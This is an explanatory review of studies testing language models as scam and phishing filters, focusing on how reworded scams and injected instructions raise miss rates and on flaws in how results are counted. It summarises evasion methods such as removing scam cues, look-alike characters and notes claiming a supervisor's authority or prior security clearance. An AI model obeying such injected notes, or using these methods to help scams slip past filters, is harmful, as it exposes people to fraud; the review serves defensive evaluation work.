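# Rewritten scam messages and the failure of language models as fraud filters

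## How a language model is used as a fraud filter, and how its failures are counted

A language-model fraud filter is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) that receives a message and answers whether it is a scam. According to *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026), security products that contain such models range from email gateways and browser extensions to fraud-monitoring dashboards. A scammer who expects such a filter can send a rewritten scam, which is a fraudulent message whose new wording makes a filter less likely to flag it but which is intended to carry out the same fraud. Research papers usually call this an "adversarial scam". Since late 2024, several research groups have measured how often the rewording works. Their results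 differ considerably, partly because they tested different filters and counted failures in different ways.

Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and its partners. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, estimates that the full cost for 2024, including unreported losses, could have been as high as $195.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives $17.7 billion for fraud committed over the internet, which overlaps with the $15.9 billion because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI.

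People who told the FTC how a fraudster had reached them most often said it was by text message. Much of the research, however, is about phishing emails, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted sender to get the recipient to reveal passwords or personal data, or to click a link.

### From message to verdict

To use a language model as a fraud filter, software first copies the message into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that begin by describing the model as an email security analyst, followed by the email and an instruction to return one of two labels, "Phishing Email" or "Safe Email". The model continues the text with a reply. A short program called a parser then searches the reply for one of the labels and turns it into a decision. The mail system can then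 deliver the message, mark it or block it.

A model's reply is generated text and may not contain a label, so the measured catch rate depends partly on how researchers parse replies and count the unclear ones. Hasan and colleagues extracted the label from long-winded replies where they could and dropped the replies that gave no clear answer. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams built on Reddit data, used a prompt that imitated an ordinary user and asked only for "SCAM" or "NOT SCAM". Commercial models could still fail to give either answer when a message contained foul language. Suppose that a filter reads 100 scams, flags 72, passes 18 and gives no readable answer on 10. Its catch rate is 80% if the researchers drop the ten and 72% if they count them as failures. A working mail system has to handle every message, so 72% is the right figure if it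 delivers by default.

The wording of the prompt also changes what the filter flags. Hasan and colleagues compared a bare request for a label with a prompt that lists five warning signs: an urgent or manipulative tone, suspicious links or sender domains, requests for sensitive information, irregular grammar or style, and a lack of professional structure. They tested both on 180 safe and 20 phishing emails. With the list, xAI's Grok-3 caught nearly all the phishing, but only about a third of the emails it flagged were phishing. With the bare prompt, it caught 65%, and about 71% of its flags were correct. Twenty phishing emails are too few for exact figures, though the gap is wide. Another weakness of the list is that three of its five signs (tone, grammar and structure) are matters of style, which a rewriter can change without changing what the email asks the victim to do.

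### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned use

In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only the instruction and the message. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains a few correctly labelled messages, and the model picks up the pattern from them without being permanently changed. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on labelled examples of the task. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026) tested models on 10,000 web addresses, half phishing and half genuine. Adding six examples to the prompt improved performance substantially, and the best model then classified 94% of the addresses correctly. Classifying web addresses is a narrower problem than classifying whole messages, so the result does not carry over directly.

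A filter can be both zero-shot and fine-tuned, because "zero-shot" describes the prompt and "fine-tuned" describes the model. *Scam Shield* (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, on scam data and then used it zero-shot. The fine-tuned model beat larger commercial models that had examples in their prompts. But Topcuoglu and colleagues found that nine language models with no training for the task did better than a fine-tuned classifier on kinds of scam that were not in the classifier's training data. The classifier was based on BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning helps most when the test scams resemble the training scams, as they did in *Scam Shield*. A scammer who keeps changing the wording reduces that resemblance.

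Older filters work on word counts. They turn each message into a list of numbers, one for each word in the filter's vocabulary, often with a weighting called TF-IDF, which gives a word a high value when it is frequent in the message and appears in few others. A statistical model learns from labelled messages how far each word counts for or against fraud, adds up the weights and flags any message whose total passes a threshold. Such a classifier is cheap to run and its errors are easy to trace, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold. But its verdict depends on particular words, so a synonym absent from the training data carries no weight. A language model uses the context of words, needs no labelled data to start, and can recognise a request for money in unfamiliar phrasing. Unlike a word-count classifier, however, it can follow instructions, which is a weakness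 because the scammer writes some of the text in its prompt.

### What the attacker can do

Most studies assume an attacker with few powers. In Hasan and colleagues' version, the attacker only writes the text of an email and does not use malicious attachments, network attacks or stolen accounts. The attacker cannot see inside the model and reaches it only by sending mail, which security researchers call a black-box attack. The defender does not know the attacker's technique in advance and uses a filter that runs on fixed instructions and does not verify who sent the email.

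Some of these assumptions make the filter look better than it would be in practice, and others make it look worse. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of phishing produced with language models, describes automated systems that generate variants of a message, evaluate them and keep the stronger ones. Experiments that rewrite each message once, without feedback, will tend to understate what such a system achieves. However, a real mail system usually checks the sender's domain and the reputation of the links before a person or model reads the text. A miss rate from a text-only experiment therefore measures one part of the defence, and a scam that gets past that part may still be stopped by another.

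### Four problems that are easy to confuse

An AI-written scam is any scam whose text came from a language model, whether or not it was written to evade filters. Someone who asks a chatbot for a phishing email may only want fluent English, and the email may be full of the urgency and login requests that filters look for. Chen and colleagues classify direct requests for phishing text separately from the rewriting of existing text to reduce detection.

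Researchers can measure the effect of rewriting a scam by running the same filter on the original and the rewritten version. If only the wording differs, they can attribute any change in the verdict to it. AI-written scams seldom have a matching original, so comparing a collection of them with a collection of human-written scams mixes the effect of authorship with every other difference between the two collections.

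Some scams are hard to spot even when nobody has disguised them. A "wrong number" text, which a stranger appears to have sent to the victim by mistake, contains no link or demand because its only purpose is to get a reply. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, a version of the Mistral model fine-tuned for fraud detection missed more scams of this reply-based type than of any other. The FBI says cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest type in its 2025 figures, typically begin with contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app, after which the scammer moves the conversation to a messaging platform. A filter that sees only the opening text has very little evidence, so its failures on such messages reflect the limits of judging a single message rather than the effect of rewriting.

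Prompt injection is text inside a message that is written as an instruction to the model in order to change its verdict. Hasan and colleagues tested six kinds, including notes claiming a supervisor's authority and notes claiming that an earlier security check had cleared the email. The scam does not have to be disguised. The attack works when the model fails to separate the operator's instructions from the message it is inspecting, and better knowledge of scams would not fix that.

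Experiments sometimes combine several of these problems in one message. Hasan and colleagues inserted each of their six notes into 189 phishing emails that a language model had already reworded, producing 1,134 test messages. When a filter lets one of these messages through, the cause may be the note, the rewording or both.

### Kinds of change

The studies change scam messages in a fairly small number of ways, often several at once. *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024), an early test of 126 rewritten scams, combined cue removal, a neutral tone, reordering and added credibility. The survey by Chen and colleagues covers most of the others.

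- Synonyms and reordering: the rewriter replaces words with near-equivalents and rearranges sentences or clauses.
- Removal of scam cues: the rewriter takes out or softens features that filters associate with fraud, such as urgency, a payment demand or a request to log in.
- Neutral tone: formal, businesslike language replaces emotional or pressing language.
- Added credibility details: the message gains references to real places or institutions, as when a loan offer acquires an office in a well-known city.
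- Added harmless talk: small talk or other innocent material surrounds the fraudulent part, a method that researchers have tried mainly on transcripts of telephone scams.
- Character tricks: letters from another alphabet that look the same on screen replace ordinary ones, so that the computer reads a different word from the one the victim sees.
- Prompt injection: the message gains text that is addressed to the model, as described above.

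Unlike the other changes, removing a cue may leave a message that is no longer the same fraud. A demand for payment, for example, makes the filter more likely to flag the message, but it is also how the scammer gets paid.

### Counting the failures

A filter that answers yes or no has four possible outcomes. It can flag a scam (a true positive, TP), pass a scam (a false negative, FN), flag a genuine message (a false positive, FP) or pass a genuine message (a true negative, TN). Recall is the share of scams that the filter flags, TP / (TP + FN), and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine messages that it flags, FP / (FP + TN). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are scams, TP / (TP + FP). Accuracy is the share of all messages that it classifies correctly. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The Matthews correlation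 coefficient (MCC) puts all four outcomes into one score:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every verdict is right and 0 means the filter does no better than chance.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages, 100 are scams. A filter with a false alarm rate of 8% would wrongly flag 792 of the 9,900 genuine messages. If scammers then reworded their messages and recall fell from 80% to 65%, the number of false alarms would still be 792, because the genuine messages would not have changed.

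| | Original scams | Rewritten scams |
|---|---|---|
| Scams flagged | 80 | 65 |
| Scams missed | 20 | 35 |
| False alarms | 792 | 792 |
| Genuine messages passed | 9,108 | 9,108 |
| Recall | 80% | 65% |
| Precision | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Accuracy | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| MCC | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The number of missed scams rises by three quarters, and accuracy moves by less than two tenths of a percentage point. The reason is visible if one writes accuracy in terms of the share of scams in the traffic, s:

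accuracy = s × recall + (1 − s) × (1 − false alarm rate)

Here s is 0.01, so a loss of 15 points of recall lowers accuracy by 0.15 points. The other 99% of the weight in accuracy comes from genuine messages, which the scammer has no reason to change. A filter that passed every message would catch no scams and still have an accuracy of 99%, well above either column of the table.

Accuracy can be misleading with real data too. Hasan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 179 English emails, nine of them phishing, and measured an accuracy of 89.9%. The precision was only 32%, because the model raised 17 false alarms while catching eight of the nine phishing emails. Labelling every email safe would have given an accuracy of 95%. With only nine phishing emails, a different verdict on one of them moves recall by 11 points.

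Test sets with equal numbers of scams and genuine messages have the opposite fault. On such a set, the invented filter's accuracy would fall from 86% to 78.5%, an obvious drop, but its precision on the original scams would be 91%, compared with 9% in the table's traffic. A reader who took the 91% as a forecast would badly underestimate the false alarms. MCC, which researchers often choose because it copes with uneven classes, also depends on the mix. The same filter scores 0.73 on the even set and 0.25 in the table, so MCC values from test sets with different shares of scams are not comparable. Recall and the false alarm rate do not depend on the mix, and readers can use them to calculate precision for whatever share of scams they expect, which is probably the best reason to prefer them. Chen and colleagues report recall and the true negative rate (1 minus the false alarm rate) alongside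 precision and MCC.

Some experiments test filters only on scams. Accuracy then equals recall, and precision is 1.00 for any filter that flags at least one message, since there are no genuine messages to flag by mistake. A filter that labeled every message a scam would score perfectly on all three measures. Hasan and colleagues report a precision of 1.00 for all their models under prompt injection and add that false positives did not increase, but their injection sets consisted entirely of phishing, so false positives were impossible.

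Papers on rewriting often report an attack success rate, the share of altered scams that the filter passes. Its meaning depends on how the researchers chose the original scams. Hasan and colleagues used only phishing emails that all three of their models had classified correctly, so rewording could only make the results worse. This selection also lets in some chance variation. When the three models classified the 189 unaltered emails again, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, scored 99.5%, which corresponds to passing one email it had caught before. That is a small change, but some of the attack success rates in the same paper are only one or two per cent, so differences of that size deserve little weight.

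## The first test: 126 rewritten scams against three language models

Chang and colleagues presented their experiment in December 2024, in a four-page paper at an IEEE conference on big data. To test whether a language model can recognise a reworded scam, they gave the models both original and rewritten scams. The models are now obsolete, but the same group used the results as the baseline for *Scam Shield* a year later.

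### Messages, models and prompts

The collection's 1,200 messages comprise 530 original scams, 126 scams rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-4, and 544 genuine messages. Most earlier datasets only separated scams from genuine messages, but Chang and colleagues also labelled the type of scam, such as romance, finance or recruitment. Because GPT-4 made several kinds of change to a message at once, the results cannot show whether the calmer tone, the missing cues or the added details had the largest effect. The experiment also counts every rewrite as a scam, although a message that no longer demands money may not be one.

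There are 126 rewrites and 530 originals. If recall on the originals was measured on all 530, the two recall figures do not compare the same messages before and after rewording. For example, if the 126 included an unusually large share of romance scams, which are hard to catch, recall on the rewrites would be lower even if rewording had no effect.

The three filters were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released to developers in March 2023; Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the models Anthropic released in March 2024; and LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model Meta released in July 2024. Chang and colleagues tested them zero-shot and few-shot. One few-shot setting included rewritten scams among the labelled examples, which was the paper's proposed remedy.

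All three models have long been superseded. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, and requests to it on Anthropic's own platforms now fail. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a public list of product lifetimes, shows both as ended on that day. Anyone with a copy of LLaMA 3.1 can still run it because Meta published its weights. Other researchers can no longer repeat the original experiment through the companies' ordinary services, which no longer offer two of the three filters or the model that wrote the rewrites. Anthropic lists the loss of access for comparative studies among the drawbacks of retiring models.

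### How many scams got through

The table gives the miss rates, calculated from the recall that Chang and colleagues report.

| | Original scams | Rewritten scams | Rewritten scams, with rewritten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18% | 33% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15% | 28% | 18% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 15% | 30% | 27% |

Rewording raised the miss rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, roughly doubling it for every model. GPT-3.5 would miss about 180 of 1,000 original scams, compared with about 330 of 1,000 rewrites. The models still flagged at least two thirds of the rewritten scams.

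The effect of chance depends on how many messages were behind each figure. If GPT-3.5 read all 126 rewrites, a recall of 0.67 means that it caught 84 or 85 of them. The standard error is then

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 126) ≈ 0.042

and the 95% interval for recall runs from about 0.58 to 0.75. The corresponding interval for the originals is much narrower, about 0.79 to 0.85, if the model read all 530. Combining the two errors gives an interval of roughly 6 to 24 points for the drop in recall. LLaMA's interval is about the same, and Haiku's runs from about 5 to 21 points. Sampling error alone is therefore a poor explanation of the drop, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about four.

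The same calculation shows that the experiment cannot rank the models. On the rewritten scams, GPT-3.5 and Haiku differ by five points, which is six or seven messages out of 126. The margin of error on that difference is around 11 points if one treats the two results as independent. They are not quite independent, because both models read the same messages. A message-by-message comparison would be more precise, but it would need the individual verdicts.

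These intervals account only for chance in which messages were sampled, not for the choice of GPT-4 as the rewriter or the instructions it received. Another model, or GPT-4 with different instructions, might have produced rewrites that were much easier or harder to catch, and 126 messages from one source give no information about that.

### Differences between types of scam

The labels for scam type matter because rewording is likely to affect some frauds more than others. A finance scam usually has to mention money, and a recruitment scam has to describe a job. A romance scam can begin with nothing but friendly conversation, so it may contain few signs of fraud for a rewriter to remove or a filter to detect.

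The clearest figures by scam type come from *Scam Shield*, which tested the group's later fine-tuned system on the same collection. The system caught 97% of finance scams, 84% of recruitment scams and 73% of romance scams. According to the paper, romance scams were harder to catch because they rely on emotional manipulation and seldom mention money openly.

The romance figure is also likely to be the least certain. The paper gives it as 0.7308, and the smallest group that can produce this number is 26 messages, with 19 caught. With 26 messages, the 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.86, which includes the recruitment result. The gap between romance and finance is probably too wide to be due to chance.

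### What the filters did with genuine messages

A high recall is only useful if the filter leaves most genuine messages alone. It is possible to work out the false alarm rate from accuracy, precision and recall, even without knowing how many scams the test set contained. Write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and s for the share of scams among the test messages. The filter catches a share sR of all messages as scams. Since a fraction P of its flags are correct, its false alarms make up sR(1 − P)/P of all messages. Every error is either a missed scam or a false alarm, so

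1 − A = s(1 − R) + sR(1 − P)/P

which gives the share of scams:

s = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

The false alarm rate then follows from s:

false alarm rate = [s / (1 − s)] × R(1 − P)/P

For example, Haiku had an accuracy of 0.70, a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.82 on rewritten scams when the prompt included rewritten examples. R(1 − P)/P is therefore 0.42, so s, the share of messages that are scams, is 0.30 / (0.18 + 0.42), or about 0.50. The false alarm rate is then about 42%.

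For the zero-shot setting, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of roughly 90% for Haiku and 80% for LLaMA. At these rates, Haiku would wrongly flag about 490 of the collection's 544 genuine messages, and LLaMA about 435. Both models had high recall, but this is weak evidence that they could recognise scams, because a program that flagged 90% of messages at random would have a recall of 90%. Even if both models had caught every scam, Haiku would have flagged scams only about 10 percentage points more often than genuine messages, and LLaMA about 20.

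In the earlier example of 10,000 messages with 100 scams, a filter with a 90% false alarm rate would flag 8,910 of the 9,900 genuine messages. Even if it caught all 100 scams, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. No mail provider could use such a filter, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

A filter that flags nearly everything will also flag most rewritten scams, so high recall on them doesn't show that the filter is robust to rewording.

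Newer models have shown the opposite weakness. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* tested GPT-5 and two newer LLaMA models, also zero-shot, and found that they raised relatively few false alarms but missed many scams. The zero-shot figures from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would handle the same messages.

### Accuracy figures that do not fit together

Adding examples to the prompt reduced false alarms, but not to a usable level. The next table shows the calculation for rewritten scams when the prompt included rewritten examples.

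| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of scams in the test | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 46% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 50% | 42% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 42% | 51% |

GPT-3.5 missed more rewritten scams than Haiku in this test, but it was still a much better filter because it wrongly flagged about one in eight genuine messages, while Haiku flagged more than two in five. LLaMA was close to useless. It was right 59% of the time, and if 42% of its test messages were scams, a program that labelled everything genuine would have been right 58% of the time.

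If all three models read the same messages, the implied share of scams should be the same for each. Rounding in the published figures explains part of the difference, since it allows a share of 48% to 52% for Haiku and 44% to 49% for GPT-3.5. But the range for LLaMA is 41% to 43%, which overlaps with neither. None of these ranges matches the counts in the collection either. Scams would make up 19% of a test of the 126 rewrites against all 544 genuine messages, and they make up 55% of the whole collection.

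The mismatch may have arisen because the researchers tested on a roughly balanced subset. They may also have dropped replies without a clear answer, which would leave each model with a slightly different set of messages. Or they may have averaged precision and recall over both classes, in which case the calculation above does not apply exactly. The false alarm rates are therefore estimates, but no plausible correction would make the zero-shot rates of 90% and 80% acceptable. The mismatch also weakens the assumption that the models were tested on all 126 rewrites. If they were tested on only 60, the margin of error on a recall of 0.67 would grow from about 8 points to about 12.

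*Scam Shield* repeats the Haiku and LLaMA results unchanged but gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5 as 0.78 instead of 0.83, without explaining the change. With the same precision and recall, an accuracy of 0.78 would imply that about 60% of the test messages were scams and that the false alarm rate was about 20%. The 2024 figure of 0.83 fits better with the results for the other two models, so 0.78 may be an error.

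Haiku's accuracy barely changed between the original and rewritten scams, although its recall fell from 85% to 72%. In a test where half the messages are scams, a 13-point fall in recall should lower accuracy by 6.5 points, unless false alarms also fall. Rewording the scams does not change the genuine messages, so there is no obvious reason why Haiku should have classified those better. A change in the proportion of scams in the test set is a more likely cause. If scams made up only 19% of the messages, the same fall in recall would lower accuracy by 2.4 points. Under either explanation, accuracy alone would suggest that the rewriting hardly affected Haiku, even though its miss rate nearly doubled.

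### The loan offer and the keyword explanation

Chang and colleagues illustrate the failure with a loan offer. The rewritten version has a neutral, businesslike tone, and the lender now has an office in a well-known city. They think such messages get past the filter because the model relies on keywords. On this account, the model has learned to associate certain words with fraud, and it does not flag the message once those words are gone.

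The explanation is plausible, and the fall in recall across models from three different companies is consistent with it. But one example cannot establish it, because the rewrite changed several things at once. The added office, rather than the missing words, may have made the model less likely to flag the message. The rewrite may also have removed real evidence. If a message no longer asks for a fee in advance, even a careful human reader who doesn't rely on keywords would have less reason to suspect it.

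The original messages may also have been in the models' training data. Much research on scams uses messages from public collections, and *Scam Shield* took its own training messages from the data-sharing site Kaggle and from ScamWarners, a website about scams. Language models are trained on large amounts of public text, which may include some well-known scams and people's warnings about them. If the 2024 test used such messages, rewording them would remove the advantage of having trained on the originals, and recall would fall even in a model that gives no special weight to particular words.

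The models' other results are partial evidence against the keyword account. Without examples in their prompts, Haiku and LLaMA flagged most of the genuine messages, which is hard to explain if they relied on the vocabulary of fraud, unless the genuine messages were full of it. GPT-3.5 provides a better test because it raised few false alarms when its prompt contained rewritten examples. In that setting, it caught 77% of the rewritten scams, even though GPT-4 had tried to remove the obvious signs. GPT-3.5 must have used something that survived the rewriting, whether the substance of the offer or a trace of GPT-4's own style.

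One pair of messages in *Scam Shield* shows that signs of fraud can survive rewriting. The original offers a part-time job handling collections and bookkeeping for a company abroad. It is clumsy, opens with "Sir/Madam" and sets a deadline. The rewritten version has better grammar, drops the deadline and mentions flexible hours. It keeps the $5,000 a month for part-time work, the handling of other people's payments and the free webmail address for a supposed company. A reader judging by content would have nearly as much reason to distrust the rewritten message as the original.

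To test the keyword explanation properly, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could remove only the suspicious words from many scams, add only the office address to others, and compare the results. They could also put the suspicious words into genuine messages. A model that relied on keywords would start to flag those messages, while one that relied on the request itself would mostly still pass them. Researchers would need to run each version through the filter more than once, because a model can return different verdicts on the same text.

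### Rewritten examples as a remedy

The paper proposes adding rewritten scams to the labelled examples in the prompt, so that the model learns what a disguised scam looks like. With these examples, GPT-3.5's miss rate on the rewrites fell from 33% to 23% and Haiku's from 28% to 18%, though both still did slightly worse than they had on the original scams. LLaMA's miss rate fell only from 30% to 27%, and its overall performance became worse.

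LLaMA's recall rose but its overall result got worse, which suggests that it caught a few more scams but also raised more false alarms. The method carries this risk for any model, because the examples teach it that a polite, well-organised message about a job or a loan can be fraudulent, and many genuine messages about jobs and loans are also polite and well organised. A stronger model may learn from the examples to look past the tone and judge the request, while a weaker one may become more suspicious of all businesslike messages. The data do not show which of these happened in any of the three models.

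The gains for GPT-3.5 and Haiku are also less certain than they look. A ten-point gain in recall on 126 messages means 12 or 13 more scams caught. If the examples turned 12 misses into catches and changed no other results, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But if the model caught 26 messages it had previously missed and missed 14 it had previously caught, the net gain would also be 12, and random variation could fairly often produce a difference that large. Recall would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one occurred.

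The source of the examples also matters. If GPT-4 wrote both the examples and the test messages under the same instructions, the examples gave the filter advance information about the attacker's style. A defender would seldom have that advantage, because scammers can switch models or change their instructions at any time. A ten-point improvement under these conditions is probably closer to the most the method would achieve than to what it would achieve against a new attacker.

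The group chose LLaMA as the model to fine-tune in *Scam Shield* because it had done badly on the rewritten scams.

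## Later experiments: rewritten phishing emails and newer models

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported a larger test on phishing emails in *Next-Generation Phishing*, presented at the same conference as Chang and colleagues' 126 rewrites. They ran eleven detectors, including three products that filter real mail, on the same phishing emails before and after rewording, so a difference between a detector's two results cannot come from a different mix of scams.

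### Eleven detectors on the same reworded emails

Afane and colleagues took 600 phishing and 600 genuine emails from the Nazario collection, a public archive of phishing mail, and 400 of each from the Nigerian Fraud collections, where most scams offer large sums of money or ask for personal details. Emails were at most 350 characters long in the first set and 650 in the second. GPT-4o then reworded every phishing email twice. For the first version, the researchers only told it to make the message calmer and more personal, leave out the usual scam cues, and still ask for the same information. For the second, they also gave it three pairs of original and reworded emails to imitate, which they had written with detectors in mind.

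Five of the detectors were language models. Three were word-based classifiers (naive Bayes, a support vector machine and logistic regression) trained on other emails from the same collections. The other three were Gmail's spam filter, the commercial email security service Proofpoint, and SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that combines many content rules and statistical checks.

The paper must have swapped the labels "true positives" and "true negatives". Only the phishing emails were reworded, but in every table the "true positives" stay the same after rewording and the "true negatives" fall. The paper's recall figures are slightly off as a result. For Gmail on the second version of the Nazario emails, it reports a recall of 83.0%, but the filter caught 483 of 600, or 80.5%. The miss rates below are therefore calculated from the counts.

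| Miss rate (%) | Nazario: original | Nazario: reworded | Nazario: reworded with examples | Nigerian Fraud: original | Nigerian Fraud: reworded | Nigerian Fraud: reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0 | 13.3 | 19.5 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
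| Gemini 1.5 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 31.0 | 3.5 | 19.0 | 22.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 5.5 | 13.7 | 30.3 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| Support vector machine | 7.5 | 11.2 | 29.8 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 20.5 |
| Logistic regression | 5.2 | 14.2 | 23.3 | 1.8 | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| Gmail | 1.8 | 6.8 | 19.5 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| Proofpoint | 1.3 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

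Every detector missed more phishing after rewording. When GPT-4o had examples to imitate in its rewrites, the language models other than Gemini 1.5 held up better than the word-based classifiers. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 judged GPT-4o's rewrites about as well as GPT-4o itself did. The comparison between types of detector is less exact for the Nazario emails, where the language models' counts add up to 800 emails instead of 1,200. The caption of that table also names the Nigerian Fraud set, while the text assigns it to Nazario.

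The instructions given to the rewriter mattered as much as the choice of filter. Gmail missed 7% of the Nazario emails in one reworded version and 20% in the other. A filter's miss rate for reworded scams therefore depends on how they were reworded, which is why Chen and colleagues compared several rewording methods across ten detectors.

The language models wrongly flagged only 1.5% to 5.3% of the genuine emails, whereas two of the models that Chang and colleagues tested had flagged most of the genuine messages they were given. The choice of genuine mail may explain much of the gap. The genuine emails in the Nazario set came from online discussions and newsletters, which have little in common with a request to confirm a password. A filter can separate the two by topic, but would probably make more mistakes with genuine password resets and delivery notices.

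Afane and colleagues, like Chang's group, attribute the failures to reliance on suspicious words, and they printed some of Llama 3's explanations. Llama 3 judged all five original emails correctly and mentioned urgency and panic in two of the three phishing cases. After rewording, it judged two of the three phishing emails genuine, saying they created no sense of urgency. For one of these, it noted that the sender's address did not look official but still called the email genuine. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but here they match the change in the text, which makes the keyword explanation somewhat more plausible for this model.

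### Gmail and mail from test accounts

Afane and colleagues tested Gmail by sending the emails to accounts they had set up and recording whether each one landed in the inbox or the spam folder. Few studies test a working product, but the conditions here differ from those of a real scam in ways that affect the result.

A mail provider can use evidence besides an email's wording, such as the sending address's history, the number of similar messages arriving elsewhere and complaints from other users. A test email sent once to a researcher's account provides none of this evidence, so Gmail would probably stop more reworded emails in a bulk campaign than it did in this test. But if the researchers sent hundreds of phishing texts from a few addresses, those addresses may have gained a bad reputation, which would have made Gmail stricter. The test is closest to a targeted scam, where the fraudster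 sends one email from an ordinary account with a clean history.

The originals were also easy for Gmail to recognise. The dataset survey in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) dates the Nazario emails to 2021 or earlier and the Nigerian Fraud emails to 2007 or earlier. Gmail has had years to learn from these texts and others like them, so its miss rate of 1% to 2% is weak evidence of how well it catches new scams.

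If the researchers sent all three versions in the same way, only the wording can account for the rise of 5 to 18 percentage points. Gmail's filtering would then depend partly on wording, which a scammer can change. The experiment doesn't give a good estimate of how many reworded scams reach real inboxes, so the difference between the versions is more informative than either rate.

### Retraining the word-based classifiers

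Word-based classifiers did badly on reworded emails, so Afane and colleagues trained each one on a set of 5,000 emails that mixed original phishing with versions reworded by a language model, once with GPT-4 and once with Llama 3. Accuracy on reworded phishing rose by an average of 10.9% for logistic regression and 10.4% for naive Bayes. The support vector machine gained the most, 12.9%, and reached 94.4%.

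The paper does not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The support vector machine's miss rate fell to less than 6%, from about 18% if they are percentage points or 16% if they are relative gains. Either way, this is a large improvement for classifiers that take almost no compute to run.

But the test set contained only reworded phishing, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. A classifier that has learned to treat phrases like "account update" as signs of phishing will flag more genuine notices from banks and IT departments. The training and test emails were also rewritten in the same way, so the gain may shrink when a scammer uses another model, as may the gain from the rewritten examples in Chang and colleagues' prompts.

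### Polished wording, injected instructions and translation

Hasan and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, and kept different kinds of change partly separate.

First, GPT-4o polished 189 phishing emails, rewriting them in professional business language with better grammar, under instructions to preserve every request. All three filters had caught the original emails, apart from the one that Claude Sonnet 4 passed on a second reading. After polishing, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 189 (4.2%), Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 (12.7%) and Grok-3 missed none. The 95% intervals are about 2% to 8%, 9% to 18% and 0% to 2%, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and the other two is unlikely to be due to chance. However, in a separate test on 170 genuine English emails, Grok-3 wrongly flagged 24%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

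GPT-4o missed more in the tests by Afane and colleagues, between 7% and 12%. The two studies used different emails and prompts, but a likely cause of the gap is the milder rewriting in the other study. Better grammar and a businesslike tone leave a deadline or a threat in place, whereas Afane's instructions removed such cues.

The second change was prompt injection. Hasan and colleagues inserted a single note redefining the filter's task into 1,000 original phishing emails. Grok-3 missed 12.3% of these emails, GPT-4o missed 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3%. The paper does not give miss rates for the same emails without the note, so the note did not necessarily cause every miss. Grok-3 was wrong on 12% of the larger set that contained the original emails, although those errors may have been mostly false alarms.

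Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o missed a smaller share of the 189 polished emails when a note was added. Across the 1,134 combinations of email and six kinds of note, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 33 (2.9%), Grok-3 18 (1.6%) and GPT-4o 13 (1.1%). Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4 had missed 24 of the 189 emails (12.7%) and GPT-4o had missed 4.2%. Only Grok-3 did worse with the notes than without them. Genuine email rarely contains instructions to a mail filter, so the note may itself have been a scam cue that made the polished emails easier to detect.

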